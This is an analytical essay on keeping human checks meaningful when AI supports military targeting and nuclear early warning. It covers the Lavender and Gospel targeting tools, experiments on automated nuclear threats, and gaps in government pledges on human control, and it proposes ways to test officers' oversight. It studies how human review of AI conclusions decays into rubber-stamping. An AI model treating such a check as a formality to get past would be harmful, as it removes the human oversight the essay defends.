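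Political leaders wanted more targets than the army had. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Daniel, 2026), an opinion article fiercely critical of Israel, relays an account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. In that account, the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by the 35th day, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by NZ Herald, found that the army used another AI tool, the Gospel, to refill its target list quickly enough to keep up the pace.

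Israel's military disputes the officers' account. Its stated rule, quoted in The Conversation, is that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify each target. The dispute resumed in September 2026 over *NAZA*, a film by Abraham and Rachel Shor. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports that the film relies on anonymous testimony from people who say they served in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The military said it could not independently verify the service and role of the interviewee behind the film's most serious claim. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that trained air force operations officers and military lawyers take part in targeting decisions.

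In October, the military published a point-by-point reply, which Ben Kimon reproduces in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026). The military describes Lavender as a database that assists analysts, not a list of approved targets. It also says the interviewees mostly knew only the early, intelligence stages of a longer process.

But the same reply says that only authorised intelligence officers identify targets, and that other staff then plan the strike and commanders decide whether to carry it out. Someone should therefore have checked at the first stage whether Lavender had marked the right person, and that is where the interviewees say they worked. A lawyer could weigh the expected civilian deaths carefully and still take the target's identity from the list. Much of both accounts could be true, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares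 earlier versions of them, also finds some common ground. Without approval logs, outsiders can't tell how many officers worked like the one who described the 20-second check.

If the officers are right, the army gave a broad permission in the Lavender case within weeks, under heavy pressure for targets, rather than drifting slowly as NASA did. The case is better evidence that an organisation can deliberately reduce a check to a formality while its rules still describe the check as independent.

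### From conventional to nuclear command

Habits like these could reach nuclear command through shared networks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon plan to connect information from all the armed services so that commanders can decide faster. The plan divides the work into "sense", "make sense" and "act", and uses AI mainly in the "make sense" stage, to organise and analyse incoming data. One of the plan's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications.

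Integration could mean only that two networks exchange messages, so it doesn't show that AI will assess nuclear attacks. The plan may also not be close to completion. In 2025 Congress's audit agency recommended that the Pentagon create a framework to guide its investments and measure progress. But if conventional forces design a combined picture for speed and a nuclear staff then relies on it, the staff also inherits those forces' decisions about what to discard and how much confidence to display. Its officers might be unable to revisit those decisions.

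Officers could also bring habits to nuclear posts from other military work. An officer who used Maven during the Iran war might later join a nuclear staff and expect its tools to be as dependable. Another might have learned to distrust such tools from the false report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. There is no public research on what habits officers bring when they change posts, and a nuclear staff with strict habits might retrain them quickly.

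### Automated threats and the incentive to weaken a check

A government might also weaken its human check deliberately, to frighten an opponent. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear state is often hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer might have a similar effect, since the prospect of retaliation wouldn't stop a computer from launching unless somebody had programmed it to take retaliation into account.

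Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on the British public and Members of Parliament. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. Participants estimated the chance of nuclear use and said whether Britain should join a NATO attack despite the threat.

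| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked | Up 12.3 percentage points | Higher | No significant change (about 39% either way) |
| Willingness to attack despite the threat | Lower (20% strongly opposed an attack, against 10.9%) | Lower, but not statistically significant | Support down about 9 points |
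| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Higher | No significant change |

In the first experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz told participants outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence from the later experiments because a real system might let people override the computer. They also had each MP respond to both versions, in random order, to get more information from a small sample. Seeing both versions may have made it easier for MPs to guess what the researchers were comparing.

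Only the first experiment clearly showed both effects, a more believable threat and a greater willingness to back down. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later summary for general readers, reports both without making that distinction. The MPs' answers are especially puzzling because the MPs became less willing to attack even though they didn't think nuclear use was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a computer was in charge, MPs may have been less certain of their estimates or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The 9-point change also amounts to only about ten MPs.

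Even in the first experiment, more than 40% of the public supported attacking despite the automated threat. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving this to its enemies, who might think it was bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results are no reason to build such a system.

The experiments concern full automation, but a state might get some of the same advantage while keeping a person in the loop. It could announce that its officers had orders to approve every conclusion from the warning computer. The announcement would be essential, because the policy can't frighten an opponent that doesn't know about it. If officers simply fell into the habit of confirming and nobody noticed, the state would run the extra risk of a mistaken launch without gaining that advantage.

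### Reasons to expect nuclear command to be different

There is no public evidence that nuclear crews now routinely confirm AI recommendations. Scharre and Depp report continuing work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks, but protecting a network is very different from judging whether an attack is real. Because of secrecy, the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be in other fields, but any claim that crews already do this is a guess.

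The age of the equipment also slows the process, because software spreads more slowly through hundreds of mismatched components than through an office network. Separate systems also preserve independent checks, like the direct sensor feeds that exposed NORAD's false alarm in 1979. Modernising the equipment would end this protection, and the plan to integrate nuclear command with other networks suggests that the Pentagon wants to modernise it.

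Nuclear forces also have a cautious culture. After the false alarms of June 1980, Strategic Air Command tightened the check its officers had to make before alerting the bombers, which is the opposite of normalisation. But that change followed an embarrassing public failure, and commanders using a machine that seldom failed would have fewer reminders to be careful.

NASA had a cautious culture and consistently followed a clear procedure for deciding on launches, but it still lost the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The investigators' findings about Columbia were similar to those about Challenger. AHRQ's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book, lists another cause she identified: knowledge was scattered among separate groups that tended to keep it secret. Nuclear command has far more secrecy than NASA did, much of it for good reason, so it might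 be hard for anyone else to notice that a crew had stopped checking.

The gravity of a decision to use nuclear weapons may be the best protection against routine confirmation. A person who believes that millions of lives depend on the next answer is unlikely to treat it like the hundredth target of a shift. But an operator on a night shift who accepts the software's dismissal of a track isn't deciding whether to start a nuclear war, and has no particular reason to feel that the stakes are so high.

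## What governments have promised about human control

Governments have mostly promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have been much vaguer about the operators who review warning data. One of the two main joint statements by nuclear powers probably covers those operators' work, but neither requires the operators to look at any evidence.

### The joint statements of 2022 and 2024

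The United States, Britain and France made the broader statement in 2022, in a document for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises only these three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. The three promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review of the same year, the United States also promised to keep a human in the loop for the same actions.

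The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the steps that inform a leader's decision. These presumably include early warning and attack assessment, and could include preparing an intelligence summary or a list of options. Which steps are covered depends on the meaning of "critical", which the three governments did not define. A warning officer's approval of an alarm surely counts. Software that removes stray tracks before anyone sees them is a harder case. A government could call this routine data processing, but it would be critical if the software removed the track of a real missile. "Involvement" also requires little, since someone who watches a console is involved.

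China made a similar but narrower promise two years later. In May 2024, the State Department official Paul Dean said at a press briefing that the United States would welcome a matching pledge from China and Russia, as GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports. On 16 November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

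*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) describes this statement as an echo of the 2022 document, but the statement omits the words "informing" and "executing". As worded, it covers the leader's choice but not the warning, assessment or advice that comes before it. One could reasonably read it more broadly, on the grounds that a leader misled by a machine's summary doesn't really control the decision, but the wording doesn't require that reading.

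Both statements are political commitments rather than treaties, so a later government could drop them without breaking any law. By early 2025, four of the five NPT nuclear powers, all except Russia, had endorsed some such statement, but the Federation of American Scientists found no agreed understanding among the four of what it meant in practice.

### American law

Congress declared in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It included among these safeguards the checking of messages from commanders and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. The section therefore concentrates on what happens after the president has decided, and sets no standard for the warning or advice the president receives.

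The section is a statute, but it reads as a declaration of principle and sets no test that a new system must pass. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed a stricter bill. According to Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, it would require human oversight of all processes that inform or execute a nuclear launch, and would deny funds to fully autonomous systems. The bill would make something close to the 2022 wording a legal duty, though Congress would still have to decide what oversight involves.

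### The UN resolution of 2025

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico led the drafting. In the resolution, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This commitment has the widest scope of these because it covers whole systems, not just the decision or the critical actions around it.

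The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" the principle that systems using AI will remain subject to human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It asks governments to report voluntarily on how they do this, "without prejudice to national security". If "nuclear-weapon states" means the same here as in the NPT, the call to publish policies leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

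The preamble comes closer than any other official text to addressing the problem of confirming a machine's conclusion. In it the Assembly worries about distorted "decision-making environments", shorter response times and misleading AI outputs. It also mentions automation bias, but as something that affects "training data and algorithmic design", whereas in the experiments described earlier the bias was in the people who took the advice. A government could respond to this paragraph by correcting its software's training data without changing its officers' habits.

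The Assembly took note of both joint statements. It credited the 2022 wording to France and Britain but not to the United States, which the resolution mentions only for its narrower promise with China. The omission may have been a drafting choice and doesn't prove that the United States has abandoned the broader promise.

| Commitment | What it covers | What the human must do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
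| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision | Have control and be involved | Political statement |
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Have control | Political statement |
| Section 1638, United States | Mainly carrying out the president's decision | Take positive action | Statute, in declaratory terms |
| General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole | Have control and oversight | Not binding |

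None of the four specifies what the human must know, how much time the human must have, or what evidence must be available apart from the machine's conclusion.

### How states voted and why

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea as voting against it, and China, India and Pakistan as abstaining. The overall vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. In the earlier committee vote, which was 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, Argentina and Burundi joined the six nuclear-armed states in opposing it (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*).

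Three of the states that voted against the resolution had promised human control in 2022, and the United States had done so again in 2024, so a vote against it did not imply support for letting machines decide. China abstained, although the resolution quoted China's own promise with approval.

The best-known American objection to UN work on AI is that it could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control of the technology. The United States raised this objection to a companion resolution on military AI in general. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, plausibly treats the American vote on the nuclear text as part of the same outlook. But that outlook doesn't easily explain the British and French votes, because neither country was among the five that opposed the companion resolution.

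In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), Britain, France and the United States jointly explain their votes on that year's nuclear resolutions. They present the NPT as the foundation for disarmament and say they believe in an incremental approach. Mexico's text also went further than the three countries' 2022 statement, in ways they may not have welcomed. It covered entire command systems and urged governments to publish how they put human control into practice.

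Cost is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. Mexico told the committee that its draft had no budgetary implications and created no new mechanism or process, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). States also voted separately on the paragraph about AI's technical flaws and on the one that placed the subject on the 2026 agenda. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists seven votes against the first paragraph in the Assembly and eight against the second. Neither paragraph drew more opposition than the resolution as a whole, so neither looks like the main obstacle.

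Countries without nuclear weapons gave more specific reasons, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text didn't address what is distinctive about human control of nuclear weapons. It also wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and thought one paragraph might overstate the risk by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Egypt also voted in favour, but complained that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear powers, who "still elected to turn their back".

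Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither joint statement. Their UN votes are weak evidence of how they would use AI, since a government may oppose a text for its disarmament language or because it dislikes outside scrutiny. Russia could probably accept the 2024 wording without changing Perimeter, at least as Blair and Yarynich described it, because people switch that system on and send the launch orders.

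### A leader who approves without reading

Suppose a satellite detects what looks like a launch. Software classifies the track as a missile, discards two other tracks that don't fit, merges the result with intelligence reports and estimates a 97% chance of an attack. It then recommends one of the prepared responses. A warning officer glances at the screen and clicks "approve". The president says yes without reading the summary or asking any questions. Officers authenticate the order and the crews launch.

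By this reference's definition, the officer and the president only confirmed the machine's conclusion. Yet the government could claim to have kept all these promises. A human made the decision, as the American-Chinese statement requires. People took positive action to carry it out, which satisfies the principle in section 1638. The software did not initiate a decision by itself, so the government also met the most specific request in the UN resolution. Its claim to have maintained "control and oversight" of the system is more debatable, but it could point out that the officer was free to reject the alarm.

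The 2022 statement is the hardest to satisfy, because it also covers the actions that inform the president. If the software had sent its conclusion straight to the president without an officer's click, the United States would probably have broken that promise but kept the one it made with China.

Governments left the standard of "meaningful human control" out of all four texts. The phrase means control that can change the outcome for good reasons, and it reflects the view that no reasonable person would call anything less "control". But the official who has to decide whether a new system complies will probably rely on the texts' wording.

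Militaries can define the human's job more clearly than any of these nuclear commitments does. Israel's stated rule for conventional targets, for example, requires analysts to examine each one independently. But precise wording doesn't guarantee that people will follow a rule, and there is a dispute over whether officers followed this one with Lavender.

The nuclear promises all rule out connecting warning computers directly to missiles, as well as making the kind of automated threat in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments. These are the most extreme uses of AI in nuclear command, and perhaps also the ones leaders were least likely to choose.

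### Whether anyone could check

Saltini and Pan point out that there is no simple way to verify these commitments. Older nuclear agreements limited objects that other countries could count. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, let inspectors visit bases and compare missiles with declared numbers until it expired in 2026. Software is much harder to inspect because a government can change it in minutes, and few governments would show a rival the programs that process their warning data.

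Even an inspector with full access would have trouble verifying human control, because the log in the example records only that an officer approved the alarm. Watching officers respond to wrong recommendations would reveal more, but it would also show a foreign government how to fool those officers.

Outsiders therefore depend on what officials choose to disclose. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the commander of STRATCOM as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped to analyse and interpret "vast data streams". This is stronger than General Cotton's statement in 2024, when STRATCOM was still developing its decision-support tools. The commander did not specify which data the software interprets or what people do with the results, so the remarks don't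 show that the United States has broken a promise. But the American-Chinese statement does not cover the interpretation of data at all.

### The case for vague wording

Diplomats can fairly say that only a vague promise was possible. By late 2024, according to Guerra, Chinese preconditions, including American concessions on Taiwan, had stalled wider progress. The promise was a single sentence about the final decision, and it required neither side to reveal or give up anything. The UN resolution called for more and won no votes from nuclear-armed states. However vague the rest of the text was, those states might still have resisted its preamble, which describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use. Even so, it seems unlikely that Biden and Xi could have agreed in Lima on details such as how a warning officer should compare satellite and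 radar data.

A vague promise can also establish a norm. Once leaders have said publicly that humans must decide, an official who proposes an automatic launch system has to explain why the country should break its promise. Other governments can also cite the promise, as the Assembly did. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control, and warned about AI in command systems. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB, reports that all nine of those countries had boycotted the parties' conference.

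However, if "human control" comes to mean that a person gives the final order, officials can meet the norm while automating everything that shapes that order. Saltini and Pan think such pledges create "a false sense of security", and would rather have states agree on a numerical limit for the risk of an accidental launch. Their criticism is strongest against the 2024 statement, because the 2022 wording at least gives a critic inside government grounds to ask who checks the information.

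Detailed promises could also be dangerous or impractical. If a state announced that an officer must confirm every alarm by radar within two minutes, an enemy would learn which radar to jam and for how long. A rule that people must review every sensor track would require American crews to keep reading thousands of false tracks a month, which could make them worse at noticing a real missile. A promise to involve people in every step, taken literally, would rule out the software that has merged radar reports since the late 1950s.

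These are good reasons for keeping thresholds, timings and sensor locations out of a public text, but not for leaving out the purpose of the human check. A government could promise that whoever approves an attack warning will have evidence besides the machine's conclusion, and time to use it, without revealing where that evidence comes from.

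## What would keep a human check meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control", which governments left out of their nuclear promises, comes from debates about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle in those debates, but *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it required. The paper proposes two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

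### Tracking and tracing

A system, including its people as well as its software, meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well, but it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. Missile-warning software could fail in the same way if most of the launches it learned from took place at a few test sites and it learned to recognise the sites.

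The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to realise that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a system can fail this condition without anyone misusing it. The programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system. If the published accounts are right, the Minab strike fits this description closely, because staff expected Maven to flag outdated entries and the company that supplied it did not think that was its job.

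For a warning officer, tracking means that the officer and the software together would have given a different answer if the "missile" had been sunlight on a cloud. This is slightly weaker than the definition of assessing, because the pair could meet it even if the officer only copied the software, provided the software were good enough. Tracing requires someone who knows, for example, that nobody has tested the software under high cloud at a shallow viewing angle. An engineer could know this, but a false alarm has to be stopped within minutes, so somebody on duty has to know it too.

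Officers also have a duty to check their equipment before an alarm occurs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who must check, before taking off, whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Designers must not make that check unreasonably hard. At the start of a shift, a warning officer could ask whether the console shows each sensor separately and whether they can reject an alarm without a supervisor's password.

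A president's reasons are broader, such as not retaliating unless an attack is real. Tracking requires the briefing to change whenever a fact relevant to those reasons changes. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can follow someone's immediate instructions perfectly but fail to serve the deeper reasons behind them. A tool would fail in this way if it produced three military options in two minutes, as the president asked, but left out the option of waiting for radar. For tracing, somebody in the chain must understand the software's limits and feel answerable for them. The president doesn't have to understand machine learning, but should be able to speak to that person.

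One limit of the account is that it doesn't require a human decision at the moment of action. It also allows a system to be under meaningful control while serving a bad purpose, and it leaves open how reliably a system must respond to the facts, since the right threshold depends on what the system is for. Amoroso and colleagues make the account more concrete for decision support. They say people must be able to check the software's detections, form their own view of its advice, judge the likely effects of acting on it, and filter the advice.

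### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An officer could look at the sensor data and record "attack", "no attack" or "can't tell" before seeing the software's conclusion. The software can run in the meantime with its result hidden.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, reports the most direct test. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. They received AI recommendations, half of which an expert panel considered misleading. When the advice was misleading, participants who had recorded their own answer first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing the right plan and reason, compared with those who had not. For example, if 40% of the second group were right, 56% of the first group would be.

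Judging first may have made people less accurate when the advice was good, though the difference was not statistically significant. Yan's best estimate is that it lowered the odds of a correct answer by 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 40% reduction to a 13% increase. If 80% of the people who saw good advice first answered correctly, the best estimate for those who judged first would be about 77%, and the true figure could be as low as 71%.

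*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern when people in Spain judged the guilt of fictional defendants from witness statements. Wrong advice from a supposed AI made their judgements less accurate, particularly when it came before they had made their own. Agudo and colleagues note that public agencies usually put the advice first. The software gives its assessment, and an official presses one button to validate it or another to change it, without stating an independent view.

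Judging before seeing the AI's recommendation reduces its influence but doesn't remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which looks like a further analysis of the pathologists' estimates described earlier, experts who had already given their own figure still moved about halfway towards the AI's, whether or not this improved their answer.

The procedure would take little time. American crews track roughly 6,500 events a month, so thirty seconds for each would add about 54 hours, spread over crews who work round the clock. A service could also reserve the procedure for events serious enough to start a conference. A more serious objection is that an officer might cling to a mistaken first answer and discount a correct warning.

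Presidents can't use this procedure on sensor data they can't read. But they could still hear what each sensor shows, and say how they interpret it, before anyone presents a recommended response.

### Showing evidence without a recommendation

Software could also present the evidence without drawing a conclusion. It might show that the infrared satellites report five objects and that radar hasn't detected them, although it should have by now if they are real.

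The best argument for this design is that AI recommendations make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying participants for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. The advice must have been mostly wrong, because without payment people answered correctly 27% of the time on their own and 7% of the time with the AI. "I don't know" is a useful answer in missile warning because everyone further up the chain of command then knows to wait for more evidence. Petrov reported a malfunction even though, by one of his own accounts, he thought the odds were 50-50. A console that offers only "approve" and "reject" forces an unsure officer to express the same false certainty.

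Showing people how confident the AI is seems to help. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people who could see this followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. That works only if the confidence figures are accurate, and nobody can check them against real nuclear attacks. A display that reads "97% likely" is also effectively a recommendation.

Interpreting evidence takes more skill and time than approving a conclusion, so this design would be a poor fit for an untrained crew. Critics could add that no display is neutral, because somebody has decided what to include and what to colour red. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports some evidence of this from a workshop where strategic analysts, former military advisers and technology developers played through a simulated nuclear crisis. Graphs and sliders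 made the AI's output seem more credible to participants even when nobody knew how the AI had reached it. Participants accepted the output when it agreed with them and disregarded it when it didn't.

In the last round, the simulation warned the groups where bias might enter but made no recommendations. Pogrebna and Paul report what participants thought of the exercise, but not whether the warnings improved their decisions, so the workshop is more a reason to test the idea than evidence that it works.

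### Why explanations can increase misplaced trust

In September 2026, the Pentagon requested tools that show their reasoning, but experiments suggest that reading the reasons may not help an officer catch a bad conclusion. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested analyses written by a language model to help people weigh an AI's predictions about income and reoffending. The researchers found no significant difference in how often people were right, followed wrong predictions or rejected right ones. *Engaging with AI* warns that when the AI is wrong, people may rely on visual explanations without checking them.

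If the software writes an equally fluent explanation for every alarm, true or false, the explanation is just as likely without an attack as with one. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so reading it should not change the officer's mind. Reading it probably will anyway, because a conclusion sounds more convincing with reasons. An explanation is useful when it includes something the officer can check elsewhere, such as "infrared only, radar coverage begins in four minutes".

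### Separate channels and separately built models

The officers who dismissed NORAD's false alarms had sensor data that did not pass through the faulty computer. A military could preserve this protection by keeping one warning channel free of AI. The channel would still need ordinary software, but engineers could trace each step from the sensor's signal to the officer's screen.

NORAD's experience is fairly good evidence for keeping a simpler warning channel alongside the AI one, but the value of doing so depends on the point at which the two stop sharing data. If both use the same satellite, the simpler channel can reveal a mistake by the AI but not a false signal caused by sunlight in the satellite's sensor.

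Keeping the second channel would mean paying for equipment and, above all, for people who stay in practice at reading it. People can also pick up an AI's mistakes and keep making them after they stop using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments on this, in which most participants classified 60 tissue samples with an AI's help and then 25 without it. Warning them about AI errors reduced the bias they acquired. An officer moved from the AI console to the AI-free one might repeat some of the AI's errors, so it may be better to staff the second channel with people who don't normally use the first.

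A second channel is useful because it can disagree with the first. Planners would object that a leader with ten minutes to decide doesn't want an argument, and this is a real drawback. The military would need a rule, set in advance, for what to do when the channels disagree. Waiting for a third source would be a sensible default.

Two AI models could provide a similar check if different teams trained them, preferably on data from different sensors, and neither model received the other's output. The officer should see each result separately, because merging them first would hide any disagreement. The main concern is that the models might not be independent enough. All developers of missile-warning software have the same limited archive of launches to learn from, and separately written programs tend to fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

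Testers could measure whether two models' errors are independent instead of assuming it. Suppose each model wrongly accepts 5 out of 100 simulated false alarms. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false alarm about once in 400 cases. If they both accept the same four, the second model catches only one of the first model's five mistakes, so its agreement adds little reassurance.

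### Training on machine failures

Crews could practise with software that sometimes gives a confident wrong answer. In Tao's simulated crises, participants who had seen the AI fail once were much less likely to follow its bad advice later, though they may simply have started ignoring all its advice. Amoroso and colleagues want training to build "reflective skepticism" and to correct the exaggerated picture of AI that marketing gives people. They also warn that experienced users may accept advice selectively, when it fits what they already believe.

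This training takes time away from other work, and an officer who learns from it only that the machine fails will reject correct warnings too. A better exercise would mix right and wrong recommendations, and instructors would explain afterwards which evidence separated them, so that trainees learn when to doubt the machine. But instructors can only simulate failures that somebody has thought of. A trainee who has practised on false alarms caused by sunlight and faulty chips may be no better prepared for a new kind of error.

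### Planting false alarms and counting the catches

Training teaches officers to catch mistakes, and tests with planted errors would show whether they do. A supervisor would occasionally give a crew a wrong machine conclusion, along with evidence that contradicts it, and record whether the crew noticed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 experts, recommends testing "the full human-AI team in realistic conditions", not only the model. A separate federation memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, suggests testing operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on the software to see how the AI and its operators respond.

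A few tests would expose a serious problem. In the earlier worked example, an independent officer caught 95% of the machine's false alarms, while one who copied the machine 80% of the time caught 19%. If each faced ten planted false alarms, the first would have about a 99% chance of catching at least eight, and the second about one chance in 19,000. Showing that a crew is very good takes more tests. For its supervisor to be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of such errors, a crew would have to catch 59 out of 59. To establish a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, it would have to catch 299 out of 299.

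How often officers override the machine in ordinary work doesn't show how well they check it. A low rate could mean that the machine is usually right or that nobody is checking, and a high rate could mean that officers are vigilant or stubborn. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) therefore separates corrective overrides, in which the AI was wrong, from detrimental ones, in which it was right. Suppose the machine is wrong in 50 of 1,000 test cases. An officer who overrides it 50 times could have caught every error, or could have rejected 50 correct recommendations and missed every error.

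| Officer | Overrides | Wrong conclusions caught, out of 50 | Right conclusions rejected, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the evidence | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |
| Always approves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always rejects | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

The first two officers have the same override rate, and the last one catches every error but is useless as a check. Supervisors need the figures in both right-hand columns, so they have to plant correct alarms as well as false ones.

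Real override rates are easy to misread for the same reason. Agudo and colleagues cite a finding that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, software that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high-risk reoffended. The low disagreement rate may reflect extreme deference, but it covers all prisoners, including the many for whom a low-risk rating was presumably correct, so we can't tell from it how often officials accepted a wrong rating.

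Supervisors could test even more directly whether officers are assessing the evidence or just confirming the machine's conclusion by keeping the conclusion the same and changing the evidence. An officer might see "attack, 97%" with matching radar tracks, then see it again weeks later with a working radar that shows nothing. If the officer gives the same answer both times, they haven't used the radar evidence.

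The main objection to planted alarms is that they are dangerous, since simulated attacks caused both NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 and the Soviet one of January 1978. Tests on an isolated simulator avoid this risk, but officers know they are being watched and will pay more attention than usual. A compromise would be to keep simulated attacks on the isolated system and plant only misclassified routine tracks in the ordinary workload, with equipment that physically stops the test data from leaving the room. Any test would still differ from a real crisis, and Shanahan calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient" because no simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command in a crisis.

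### Protecting people who override

A service could reduce the blame that discourages officers from overriding the machine by judging them on whether their answer was reasonable given the evidence they had, rather than on how it turned out. If officers recorded their own judgement before the machine gave its answer, the record would help to show what they had seen and thought.

Incentives affect how people treat a machine's advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that a different reward scheme significantly reduced overreliance on AI in an experiment with 180 people. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paying people for accuracy made them more likely to override the AI, and their answers improved. Neither experiment involved a chain of command, where the reward is career advancement and the person who grants it may have approved buying the software.

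Protecting officers who override a recommendation would mean tolerating some bad overrides, and critics could say that it rewards indecision. The protection should not cover an officer who never looked at the data. A harder problem is that formal rules don't remove informal pressure. Participants at Pogrebna and Paul's workshop thought that objecting was socially difficult once a group had settled on a provisional view, and that doubt had to be built into the procedure. One way would be to require a particular officer at every conference to give the best case that the alarm is false. Nobody would then have to volunteer for the role, although the speech could become a formality.

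### Removing the need to decide within minutes

All of these measures are easier with more time, and a government can gain it by giving up plans to launch before an attack lands. The Arms Control Association urges nuclear states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about self-driving cars. If a car can't deal safely with cyclists, engineers can improve the car, but the city can also build separate lanes.

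Under such a policy, an officer could wait for radar, compare two channels and call another command centre without using up the president's only chance to respond. Officers would also learn that an alarm was false when no missile arrived. At the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, one panelist argued that slowness is itself valuable because it gives diplomacy and other human channels time to work.

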